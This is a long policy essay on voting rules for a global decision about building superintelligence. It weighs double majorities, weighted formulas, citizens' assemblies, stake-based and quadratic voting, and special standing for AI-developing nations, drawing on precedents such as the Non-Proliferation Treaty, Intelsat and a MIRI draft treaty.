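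Global bodies already use double majorities for some decisions. Forethought notes that the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries can change its founding agreement only with the approval of three-fifths of its members, who must together hold four-fifths of the voting power. Voting power in the fund depends partly on contributions, so the four-fifths requirement protects donors rather than large populations.

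Some reformers want to let the General Assembly pass binding resolutions, with other counts besides the number of states as a safeguard. A proposal published by the World Federalist Movement – Canada (2017) would allow this where the Security Council can't or won't act effectively. A binding resolution would need two-thirds of the states present and voting, and the states in favour would also have to represent a minimum share of the world's population, provisionally 50%.

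The peace campaigner Richard Hudson proposed a voting rule he called the Binding Triad. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes it as requiring a majority of states, a majority of people and a majority of the money members contribute to the UN. A resolution that won all three would have the force of international law. Supporters expect such a result to be highly legitimate, and they have a point, since the losers could hardly say that the winners had only numbers or only wealth behind them.

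But each count that a proposal must win gives its opponents another way to defeat it. The next table applies these rules to the UN's 193 members, assuming they all vote. The middle column shows the smallest share of humanity whose governments can block a proposal, and the last column shows the smallest number of governments that can.

| What a proposal needs | Smallest share of humanity that can block | Fewest governments that can block |
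|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of states | 0.9% | 65 |
| Two-thirds of population | 33% | 2 |
| EU rule (55% of states, 65% of population) | 2.4% | 4 |
| Two-thirds of states, half of population | 0.9% | 7 |
| Binding Triad with simple majorities | 3.4% | 5 |

Under the Binding Triad, the 97 smallest states, with 3.4% of the world's people, could block a proposal. The seven most populous states or the five biggest contributors to the UN budget could also block one. At the rates for 2019 to 2021, those five contributors were the United States, China, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, which together paid 53% of the budget.

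Requiring a proposal to win an additional count can never improve its chances. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning each count. If the counts always agree, its chance stays at 60% with two or three counts. If they are independent, its chance falls to 36% with two and 22% with three. If they disagree as often as possible, it falls to 20% with two and zero with three. Real counts overlap because the same governments vote in all of them, so the effect would be somewhere in between.

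Requiring a second majority therefore favours the default, as raising the threshold does. Under a permission rule, a double majority makes it harder to approve building, while under a prohibition rule it protects the developers. A government that proposed a double majority for a treaty banning superintelligence might sincerely want the treaty to be legitimate, but its proposal would also make the ban less likely.

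People who fear building superintelligence too early more than waiting too long could require majorities of both states and people to permit it. Apart from ties and abstentions, this is the same as letting a majority of either forbid it, because a proposal that must win both counts fails if it loses one. The rule sounds much more radical when described the second way, though, and governments might be less willing to accept it.

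### Combining the counts in one formula

Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposes to combine the same three considerations in a single vote. Each state would have a weight

*W* = (*P* + *C* + *M*)/3,

where *P* is its percentage of the population of all UN members, *C* is its percentage of contributions to the UN budget and *M* is its percentage of the membership, which is 0.518% for every state in a UN of 193. The three terms stand for people, money and sovereign equality.

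Lopez-Claros and colleagues updated the weights with 2017 figures, using each state's share of the world economy for *C*. India had 17.9% of the population, 5.4% of the economy and 0.518% of the membership, so its share of the votes would be the average of the three, 7.9%. China would get 12.0% and the United States 8.3%. Every state would get at least 0.17% from the membership term alone.

Under the Binding Triad, a proposal fails if it has too little support in any one count, but the formula takes an average, so strong support in one count can make up for weak support in another. Rich states could therefore help to outvote populous ones, which a separate population threshold would prevent. The formula also avoids creating new ways to block a proposal, although with the updated weights and a two-thirds rule, six states (China, the United States, India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil) could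 still block one together.

| How votes are shared out | India and China together | The 129 smallest states |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 1% | 67% |
| Square root of population | 9% | 31% |
| Average of population, economy and membership | 20% | 25–31% |
| Population | 35% | 9% |

With equal votes, the 129 smallest states can pass any measure that needs two-thirds. Under either compromise, they would fall just short of blocking such a measure on their own and would need the votes of only a few larger states.

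By Schwartzberg's 2004 calculation, 33 states would gain influence if the UN adopted the formula and 158 would lose it. He told the losers that they would still have 38% of the votes, with about 21% of the population and paying 8% of the budget, and that 38% of the votes in a powerful Assembly was much better than 83% in a powerless one. This argument is persuasive to a small state that wants the UN to act, but much less so to one that is content with what happens if the UN does nothing, since a weak Assembly can't interfere. On superintelligence, a small state that feared extinction could easily accept the offer while one that hoped to host data centres rejected it.

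The choice of terms is also open to dispute. Lopez-Claros and colleagues worry that the formula would reward governments for faster growth in population and output, even where slower growth might be better for people. They also have misgivings about giving every state an equal share, which they compare to the US Senate, where a citizen of Wyoming counts about 70 times as much as a citizen of California. But they think it could make sense as a transitional measure to persuade small countries to accept the change. There is a separate dispute over whether money should count at all in a decision that puts everyone's life at risk.

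### Asking people directly

None of these formulas addresses the objection that governments would cast their citizens' votes, but a world referendum would, at least in principle. Suppose country A has 60 million people, of whom 55% want superintelligence, and country B has 40 million, of whom 10% want it. If each government follows its own majority and votes in proportion to population, permission wins by 60 million to 40 million. In a referendum, permission would lose by 63 million to 37 million. A referendum also doesn't need Penrose's rule, because every ballot goes directly into a single count.

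Governments would still have to run the vote, and many of them control the news or punish dissent. Some governments would refuse to take part. If China stayed out and the rule required two-thirds of all the world's people, a proposal would need support from 80% of everybody else. If the rule required only two-thirds of those taking part, the result would bind 1.4 billion people who had no chance to vote.

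A citizens' assembly would be easier to organise. Its members are ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. A random sample of 1,000 people from around the world would include about 178 Indians, 170 Chinese and 42 Americans. The 129 smallest states would have about 88 members between them, but the chance that any of the 1,000 came from Tuvalu would be about 1 in 900. Organisers could reserve places for small peoples, but that would bring back the unequal weights that random sampling is meant to remove.

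The assembly's great advantage is that members would have time to learn about a subject that most referendum voters would know only from headlines. Its disadvantage is that nearly everyone on Earth would have no vote. Many people on the losing side wouldn't accept that 1,000 strangers had the right to gamble with their lives, however carefully those strangers had listened. Chance could also decide a close vote. If exactly two-thirds of humanity would say yes after the same discussion, the yes vote in a randomly chosen assembly of 1,000 would usually be within three percentage points of that figure, and about half of such assemblies would fall short of the two-thirds threshold.

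In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, suggests combining several methods. AI systems would first ask as many people as possible what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would draft a set of principles within months. People would then discuss the principles with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft.

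Some evidence suggests that the early stages are practical. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University ran online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, but the subject was harassment in virtual reality, which gave governments little reason to interfere. Landemore admits that the consultation might be unrepresentative, and that the AI systems summarising it could distort what people said. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models often had more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed.

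A verdict on superintelligence poses a further problem because AI companies would run the consultation and have an enormous interest in the answer. Landemore proposes using several models that can challenge one another, but their makers might all want permission to build superintelligence. She would also have the UN convene the final assembly so that companies didn't own the result.

The outcome would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court would enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to shared research or computer chips. That may be enough for a statement of principles, but it is too weak for a decision on whether to build superintelligence, because a single developer could make the decision pointless by ignoring it.

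Schwartzberg proposes a World Parliamentary Assembly alongside a reformed General Assembly. The new assembly would begin as an advisory body, which the UN could create without amending its Charter, and would gradually gain the power to pass binding legislation. Small countries would at first have more seats than their populations justified, as they do in the European Parliament, but the distribution would move slowly towards one person, one vote.

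A simpler combination would give each government one vote, let people vote directly in a separate count, and require a majority in both for permission. China's leaders would then have one vote out of 193, and its citizens would have 17% of the ballots if they could cast them freely. This answers the objection about unelected governments better than any weighting formula does, but it would be the hardest of these rules to put into practice because it needs honest elections in countries that have never held them.

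## Should those with more at stake have more votes?

Some philosophers think that people with more at stake in a decision should have more say in it. Equal votes seem fair if superintelligence would affect everyone equally, but a healthy teenager and a dying patient stand to gain and lose very different things from it.

### Everyone a decision affects

The argument for giving more votes to those with more at stake starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas starts geoengineering on his own. Americans might benefit and let him continue, while people elsewhere suffer worse storms and have no democratic way to stop him. An American company that built superintelligence would put foreigners in much the same position.

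The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that including everyone affected by a government's decisions was very likely the best general principle for deciding who should take part in a democracy. But he saw that it could have strange implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

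Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the principle extends the vote much further than that. Votes can't go only to the people whom a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on the decision, and the voters must be chosen before they can make it. If Americans voted not to build superintelligence, for example, Kenyans would never face the danger and would seem to have needed no vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Ideally, he concludes, this would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

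*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects that a principle this broad can't determine who belongs in an electorate, which was its original purpose. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would limit it to the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. The narrower version makes no difference for superintelligence, because a US decision to let a company build it would foreseeably affect everyone on Earth. Both versions would give everyone a vote, but they don't show that the votes should be equal.

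Goodin (2011) sees no harm in including people with nothing at stake, arguing in *Democratically Binding* that they would vote at random and not change the result. This is wrong if they greatly outnumber those with something at stake. Suppose a decision matters only to a village of 1,000 people, and the other eight billion vote by tossing a coin. The typical gap between their yes and no votes would be about 90,000, so even a unanimous village would win barely more than half the time.

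### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, meaning how well their life goes rather than how much money they have. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a stake. They think equal votes are right for most national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in the result. People with no stake get no vote, so a village would decide alone on a matter that affects only its residents.

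Suppose six out of ten people would gain 1 each from a proposal and the other four would lose 3 each. If each person has one vote, the proposal passes six to four, although the losses total 12 and the gains only 6. If votes are proportional to stakes, the four opponents have 12 votes and the six supporters have 6, so the proposal fails and the group avoids a net loss of 6.

If everyone votes for their own interests, the votes in favour always equal the total gains and the votes against always equal the total losses. The side with more to gain or lose therefore wins. A minority of four can beat a majority of six only if its average stake is more than one and a half times as large. If the four lost only 1.2 each, they would have 4.8 votes and lose, as they should. (A threshold of *h*/(*b* + *h*) does the same job using average gains and losses, while proportional votes also allow for differences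 between individuals.)

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result that can give priority to people who are badly off. Suppose each person's stake is the change in the square root of their welfare. A poor person whose welfare rises from 4 to 9 and a rich person whose welfare falls from 100 to 81 then get equal votes, because both square roots change by 1, even though the rich person loses almost four times as much welfare as the poor person gains.

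Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group able to measure stakes this well would still need to vote, because the size of a person's stake doesn't show which option they favor. A council may know that a new road matters a great deal to the people living beside it without knowing whether they want it.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends giving people votes in proportion to their stakes with an example of three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. With proportional votes, they all pass, so everyone gets the result they care about most. This is a good argument for a group that makes many decisions, but a global verdict on superintelligence is a single decision, and the people who are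 outvoted may not get a later vote that they can win.

### Who gains from speed?

If superintelligence killed everyone, each person would lose one life, so votes in proportion to stakes would be equal. Counting years instead of lives makes the stakes unequal, since a 20-year-old might lose 60 years and an 80-year-old only ten. The stakes diverge further if they include illnesses that AI might cure, poverty it might end, jobs it might replace, or power that one country might gain over another.

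Bostrom quantifies some of these differences in his work on the timing of superintelligence. His simplest model compares building it immediately with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would reduce their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising that average to about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, building it increases expected years of life if the risk of extinction is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, so the result depends heavily on how much AI could slow ageing.

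In a second model, the world can delay superintelligence while research makes it safer. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If people also value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, Bostrom gets 2.6 and 11.3 years instead. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay is zero when the risk starts at 20% and 6.7 years when it starts at 50%.

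In the version without discounting, the best time to build is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ is the rate after a success and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 for everyone. Using other life expectancies in the same formula shows how widely people's interests differ.

| Expected years left | Risk at which building becomes best | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
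|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

These figures assume that each person's chance of dying stays the same every year, which is unrealistic, especially for the young. But the pattern matches Bostrom's conclusion that old and sick people should prefer an earlier date because they have less time to wait. He says the poor should also prefer an earlier date because they have less to lose and more to gain, so he thinks giving priority to the worst-off would make the best date earlier.

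Someone who believes that life beyond about seventy adds little would disagree, since on that view the old have little to gain, while the young could still lose most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks it mistakes the miseries of old age for a limit on how much life is worth having, and superintelligence might remove those miseries. He also worries that if the people in charge are always healthy and have decades left, they may postpone superintelligence forever, with each new group finding its own reasons to wait. That worry is a reason to ensure that old and sick people have a say, though not necessarily extra votes.

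### The weights depend on the danger

Anyone who wanted to turn such calculations into votes would first have to estimate the risk of extinction. The table shows how building superintelligence would change the expected years of life of a young person with 60 years left and an old person with 10, assuming that success would give each of them another 20.

| Risk of extinction | Young person | Old person |
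|---|---|---|
| 10% | +12 | +17 |
| 30% | −4 | +11 |
| 50% | −20 | +5 |
| 80% | −44 | −4 |

If people have votes in proportion to the years they stand to gain or lose, whoever estimates the risk could decide the result before anyone votes. Suppose there are equal numbers of young and old people, and the old vote to build while the young vote against. If the official estimate of the risk is 30%, the old have nearly three times as many votes as the young, and building wins by 11 to 4. If the estimate is 50%, the young have four times as many votes as the old, and building loses by 20 to 5.

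The assumed benefit matters just as much. If success would give both people 1,400 years, then at a 50% risk the young person's expected gain would be 640 years and the old person's 690. Their votes would have almost equal weight, and both should want to build.

### Older Americans are more worried

Young and old people's attitudes don't seem to match these calculations. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 41% of American voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 26% were more excited than concerned, compared with 12% in the older group.

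The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points for the whole sample and perhaps seven to nine points for each age group, since each had only about 200 to 400 people. A gap of 32 points is still too large to be sampling error.

The question is a bigger problem than the sample. Its wording, "more excited about the growth of AI, or more concerned about the risks", may have made an older person think of phone scams rather than superintelligence. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems is closer to the subject, and 74% of the youngest group favoured one, compared with 86% of all voters. Older people therefore seem more cautious about powerful AI too, although in Bostrom's models they would gain most from faster development.

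Bostrom acknowledges that groups may disagree about how risky AI is, that an old person may care more about a grandchild than about living longer, and that people can misjudge their own interests. Häggström is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. Anyone who expects that, whatever their age, has no selfish reason to hurry the development of superintelligence.

Proportional votes can work even if we guess wrongly which way people will vote, because the weights depend only on the size of their stakes. They work less well when people vote for someone else's benefit. Suppose a sick grandmother gets extra votes because superintelligence might cure her, and she uses them against it for her grandson's sake. The number of votes then reflects her stake, but she casts them for his interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey aren't troubled by voters who care about others, since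 they expect such votes to help the better option win. That is plausible if she knows what is better for him, but the dispute over superintelligence is largely about which option is better for people like him.

### Who would measure the stakes?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, for example to determine whether a lost job matters more than a lost year of life. They admit they have no ready-made method. For a global verdict, governments would have to agree on what justice requires, which they have never done, before they could allocate votes.

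The effect of weighting votes by stakes would depend heavily on how the rule treats children. If the world's two billion children have 65 years left each, they have roughly 40% of living people's expected remaining years. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give parents extra votes on major political issues, because they think the whole electorate can represent children's long-term interests just as well. But then children would not affect the weights at all, even though they have the most years to lose. People not yet born may have even more at stake, but they cannot vote, and Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised".

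Another fear is that the rich would claim the most votes because they own the most. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a large interest. A billionaire with a bad investment may have less at stake than a few poor people who would lose a place their way of life depends on. Likewise, an investor in AI companies has less at stake than you would expect from her portfolio if she would live comfortably either way. A government could still claim that its whole people's future was at stake. A state with advanced AI might also demand extra votes on a different ground, its capacity to build superintelligence.

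If people could declare their own stakes, they would have reason to exaggerate. In the example of ten people, the six supporters would lose by 6 votes to 12 if everyone were honest. If they each claimed a stake of 3 instead of 1, they would win by 18 to 12, so the opponents would have to raise their claims too. A limit of 10 would stop the claims from rising further, but then everybody would claim 10 and all the votes would be equal again.

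### Paying for extra votes

Quadratic voting is designed to make exaggeration expensive. Posner and Weyl recommend it for democratic politics in *Voting Squared* because equal votes ignore differences in how much people have at stake. Voters can buy as many votes as they like, but *x* votes cost *x*² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

If the result is worth *u* dollars to a voter and each extra vote has a probability *p* of deciding it, an extra vote is worth *pu* dollars. Someone who already has *x* votes pays roughly 2*x* dollars for the next one, so the voter stops buying at about *x* = *pu*/2. Somebody with three times as much at stake therefore buys three times as many votes. In the example of ten people, if each supporter buys one vote for $1, each opponent buys three for $9. The proposal fails by 12 votes to 6, and nobody has to measure the stakes.

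Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, explain that only a quadratic price has this effect, and only if voters agree about *p*. Each voter's payment is shared equally among the other voters. Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness. One person pays $100 for ten votes, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only $10 in total, so a bloc of allied governments could buy votes far more cheaply than a government acting alone.

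For a global verdict, unequal wealth seems to me at least as serious. Suppose a farmer and an investor have equally much at stake, but a dollar matters 100 times as much to the farmer. If the farmer buys one vote for $1, the investor will buy 100 votes for $10,000. The rising price of votes limits the investor's advantage but doesn't remove it. Similarly, if all governments thought their survival was at stake, each would spend everything it could raise, and one with 10,000 times as much money as another would get 100 times as many votes.

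Organisers could keep wealth from affecting the result by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend instead of money. With 100 credits and four issues, a person who cares equally about all of them can buy five votes on each, while a person who cares only about superintelligence can buy ten votes on that. But if superintelligence is the only issue, the credits have no other use, so everyone spends all 100 and gets ten votes, which amounts to one person, one vote.

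Adding votes on climate or trade would give the credits another use, but people's choices would show only how much they cared about superintelligence compared with those other issues. A dying patient whose life was at stake and an investor who stood to gain or lose a fortune might both spend all their credits on superintelligence.

Since a worldwide vote on everything is impossible, Goodin proposes as a fallback that international law compensate people whose interests a decision harms. That could work for workers who lose their jobs and countries that give up a lead in AI, and it would avoid deciding in advance how much their votes should count. But compensation can't help someone who dies waiting for a cure, or anyone after human extinction.

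## Should nations that develop advanced AI have special standing?

The United States and China could ask for extra votes on the grounds that they could keep building superintelligence whatever the rest of the world decided. They would not need to claim that they have more at stake than anyone else.

Most AI computing capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% to other countries. China's share is hard to pin down because some of its chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate would be roughly a third of all the computing power in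 China.

For now, "AI-developing nations" mainly means the United States and China, and other countries can't easily catch up. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, cites an estimate that private investment in AI reached almost $286 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China (which leaves out much of the Chinese state's own spending). It concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending dollar for dollar.

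### What the developers can claim

A ban would burden some countries far more than others. Tuvalu has no leading AI companies to restrain, while the United States would have to stop its largest companies from using their data centres for their intended purpose. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. With equal votes, 191 governments that gave up little could impose most of the burden on the other two, which is the kind of exploitation that Posner and Sykes warn about.

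But a limit on pollution also falls mainly on polluters, and few people think factory owners should have extra votes on it. A heavy burden may entitle a country to compensation, but it's harder to see why it should let that country decide how much danger everyone else must live with.

Developers also know more, because their engineers train the models, run the safety tests and see failures that outsiders may hear about months later. If votes are evidence about whether superintelligence would be safe, better-informed voters should count for more. By a standard result, a voter who is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, should have a weight proportional to ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the same logarithm as in the earlier threshold formula. A government that is right 80% of the time should then get about 3.4 times as many votes as one that is right 60% of the time.

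If the United States and China are right 80% of the time and the other 191 governments are right 60% of the time, weighting votes by accuracy would give the two a combined share of about 3.5%. If the other 191 only repeated what 13 groups of advisers told them, that share would rise to about a third. Neither figure comes close to a majority for one country, and both depend on a government with a great deal of money at stake reporting its evidence honestly. Seats on a technical committee, with a duty to share test results, would make better use of expertise than extra votes.

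The argument from power is more convincing. If 191 states banned superintelligence and the two leading developers kept building it, the ban would achieve almost nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two could enforce the pause worldwide.

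The two powers also need other countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands has a small fraction of America's computing capacity, but its cooperation might matter nearly as much.

A treaty may need a state's signature without having to give that state special votes afterwards. The United States and China can already refuse to join, as any state can. They might demand special standing within the treaty as a condition of signing, and the other governments can bargain over that demand.

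### Judges in their own cause

A government that hosts the leading AI companies would be voting on whether their product was safe, with its own tax revenue and military advantage depending on the answer. The UN Charter only partly addresses this kind of conflict of interest. It requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement, where a permanent member can veto action against itself.

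The United States and China have about 21% of the world's population, so if superintelligence killed everyone, nearly four out of five of the dead would be from other countries. Giving the two governments a veto would let them reject a ban on behalf of billions of people who never voted for either.

Special standing could also encourage the race that the vote is meant to control. Suppose votes followed computing capacity and a proposal needed 85%, as some decisions do at the International Monetary Fund. The United States, with 72% of capacity, could block any proposal by itself, while China, with 10%, could not. But if China increased its capacity by 60% while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would pass 15% and it would gain a veto, so the rule would give China a reason to build faster.

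### A date nobody can race to meet

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, deals with this problem by setting a cutoff date. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. By the time governments began signing the treaty in July 1968, it was too late for any other country to qualify. The five may keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament, and each can veto amendments.

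A treaty on superintelligence could similarly give standing to states that had a certain amount of computing capacity on a past date. A future date would be much worse, because states just below the threshold would hurry to reach it.

Even a past date works only if governments believe it will never move. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 and has never joined the treaty, because it would have to give up its weapons to do so. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from a rule that had blocked most of its nuclear trade. A government behind in AI might conclude that a large enough latecomer can get an exception. Still, as Scher and colleagues note, people generally credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons outside it.

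AI capacity is also harder to date than a bomb test, which shows up on seismographs around the world. Whether China qualified might depend on how many smuggled chips it had on the chosen day, which would give China a reason to exaggerate the number.

The bigger problem with using a fixed date is that the best reason for special standing is a state's ability to wreck the verdict, and that ability can change. If Indian companies led the field in ten years, a list based on today's capacity would give special standing to states whose cooperation mattered less and deny it to India, whose cooperation was essential. Updating the list as capacity changed would avoid this, but it would bring back the incentive to race. The strength of that incentive would depend on whether developers got a veto, a seat or only extra votes.

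### Vetoes, seats and weights

The five permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes because they insisted on them when they founded the UN. Forethought adds that smaller countries insisted in return on a high threshold, so that the great powers would also need votes from other members. Decisions require nine of the fifteen votes, so the five need at least four of the ten elected members. Forethought describes the result as gridlock by default.

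A veto for permanent members might suit a rule that forbids superintelligence until a vote permits it, since any of them could keep it forbidden. Under a rule that allows superintelligence until a vote bans it, the same veto would let any of them protect its own companies. A founding treaty could let developer nations veto permission but not a ban. They would probably dislike this, since they are likely to want the veto over a ban most, to protect their companies.

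Vetoes on the UN Security Council also last a long time, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members. Britain and France still have the standing they won in 1945.

The United States tried to restrict the veto when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the UN that an international authority control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from research to the supply chain. He demanded that no state be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. His reasoning was sound, because a rule can't restrain great powers if each of them can suspend it in its own case.

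The Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse. Most UN members sided with the United States at the time, so without a veto, an American-led majority could have outvoted it. The United States also meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

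Reserved seats give developers a milder advantage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a Board of 35 governments. According to Forethought, 13 seats go to states with advanced atomic technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. The 13 can't pass anything alone, since a majority is 18. But together they could block a budget, which needs two-thirds, or 24 votes.

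The outgoing Board picks the most advanced states each year, so the list can change as technology spreads. States still gain something by catching up, but one vote in 35 is a much smaller reward than a veto. One weakness of this method is that sitting members judge who deserves a seat.

Weighted votes can give a member a veto even if the rules don't name one. The United States holds about 16.5% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, enough to block any decision that needs 85%. Those decisions include changes to the quotas that determine the votes, so the United States would have to agree to any change that ended its veto. Forethought considers the American share too large and the Chinese and European shares too small, and says the 85% rule is blocking a correction.

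Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, had a more flexible arrangement. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted the good publicity of an international project and gave up some control to get it. Under the interim agreements, its share of the votes could never fall below 50.5%. If members weren't unanimous on an important matter, a decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. After 60 days, the additional votes required fell to 8.5 points for some decisions, including budgets and launches, and the United States could find those votes outside Europe.

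The falling requirement kept a minority from blocking a satellite launch forever. In a vote to permit superintelligence, the same rule would be alarming, because opponents who won the first round would lose much of their protection two months later. A more encouraging precedent came in 1973, when the permanent agreements capped the American share at 40%. The United States, the leading country, accepted less standing once the project depended on it less.

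Drafters can also give developers a veto over whether a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations, and it can't enter into force until all of them ratify it. Nearly 180 states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

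The strongest rule based on the argument that no verdict holds without the developers would require every listed developer to ratify, as the nuclear test ban treaty requires of 44 listed states. If each of 44 states were 95% likely to ratify and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify is about 10%. If the list included only the United States and China, the chance would be about 90%. But the short list would leave out states that might become developers later, which is why the test ban's drafters wanted a long one.

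The treaty partly succeeded, because it created a strong expectation that states wouldn't test nuclear weapons. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested in its first 25 years. The world can tolerate three countries doing that, but it could not tolerate even one company building an uncontrollable superintelligence.

### Two governments with a veto each

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would give the two leading powers almost complete control. Its Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, would act only by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says those two would be the members "initially and perhaps ultimately". Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council would let the treaty adapt faster because fewer governments would have to agree to each change.

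Either government could veto lifting the draft's ban on the largest training runs. Smaller runs that require approval would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Because these runs are not allowed by default, a veto protects safety.

Under the article on amendments, other members could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. But the Council could ignore their suggestions, and an amendment would take effect as soon as both Council members agreed. If the United States and China agreed to build superintelligence, they could make it legal over the objections of 191 states with 79% of the world's people.

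The two vetoes could also weaken the ban from within. The Council adopts the budget by consensus, so either member could deny the inspectors funding. Consensus is also needed for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site and, it seems, for a finding that a member has broken the treaty. If China suspected a secret project in Nevada, the United States could therefore block the inspection with the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

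Even the limit on training could become less effective without a vote to raise it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. The draft restricts research to stop this decline. If the decline continued at that rate for three years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would require 27 times as much computing today. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit at once, but the reduction would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

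The two powers would keep to the treaty mainly because each could watch and threaten the other. Each would use its own intelligence services to check on the other, and the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence, up to sabotage and air strikes as a last resort. Kenya would have the same legal right as China to disable an American data centre, but in practice it would have to rely on China to police the United States.

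A member could also leave, after giving 12 months' notice that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to surrender or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still be a target for Protective Actions. These terms are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice and no surrender of equipment.

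These terms might well keep a small state from withdrawing, but their effect on the United States or China depends heavily on whether the other is willing to enforce them. The article doesn't suspend a departing Council member's vote, so that member could help decide who takes custody of its own chips. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal is a hard problem and mention stronger remedies, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. These switches would work even if a government stopped obeying the treaty, unless it had already found a way to disable them.

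### A majority for the United States

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, in which a group of mostly democratic countries would build advanced AI together, and eventually superintelligence. They would stop their companies from training the most advanced models outside the project. Because the project's aim is to build superintelligence, members would not vote on whether to build it, though they would vote on when to release each system.

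The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would vote according to their shares in the project. The United States would have 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that agreed not to train leading models themselves would have 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

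Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

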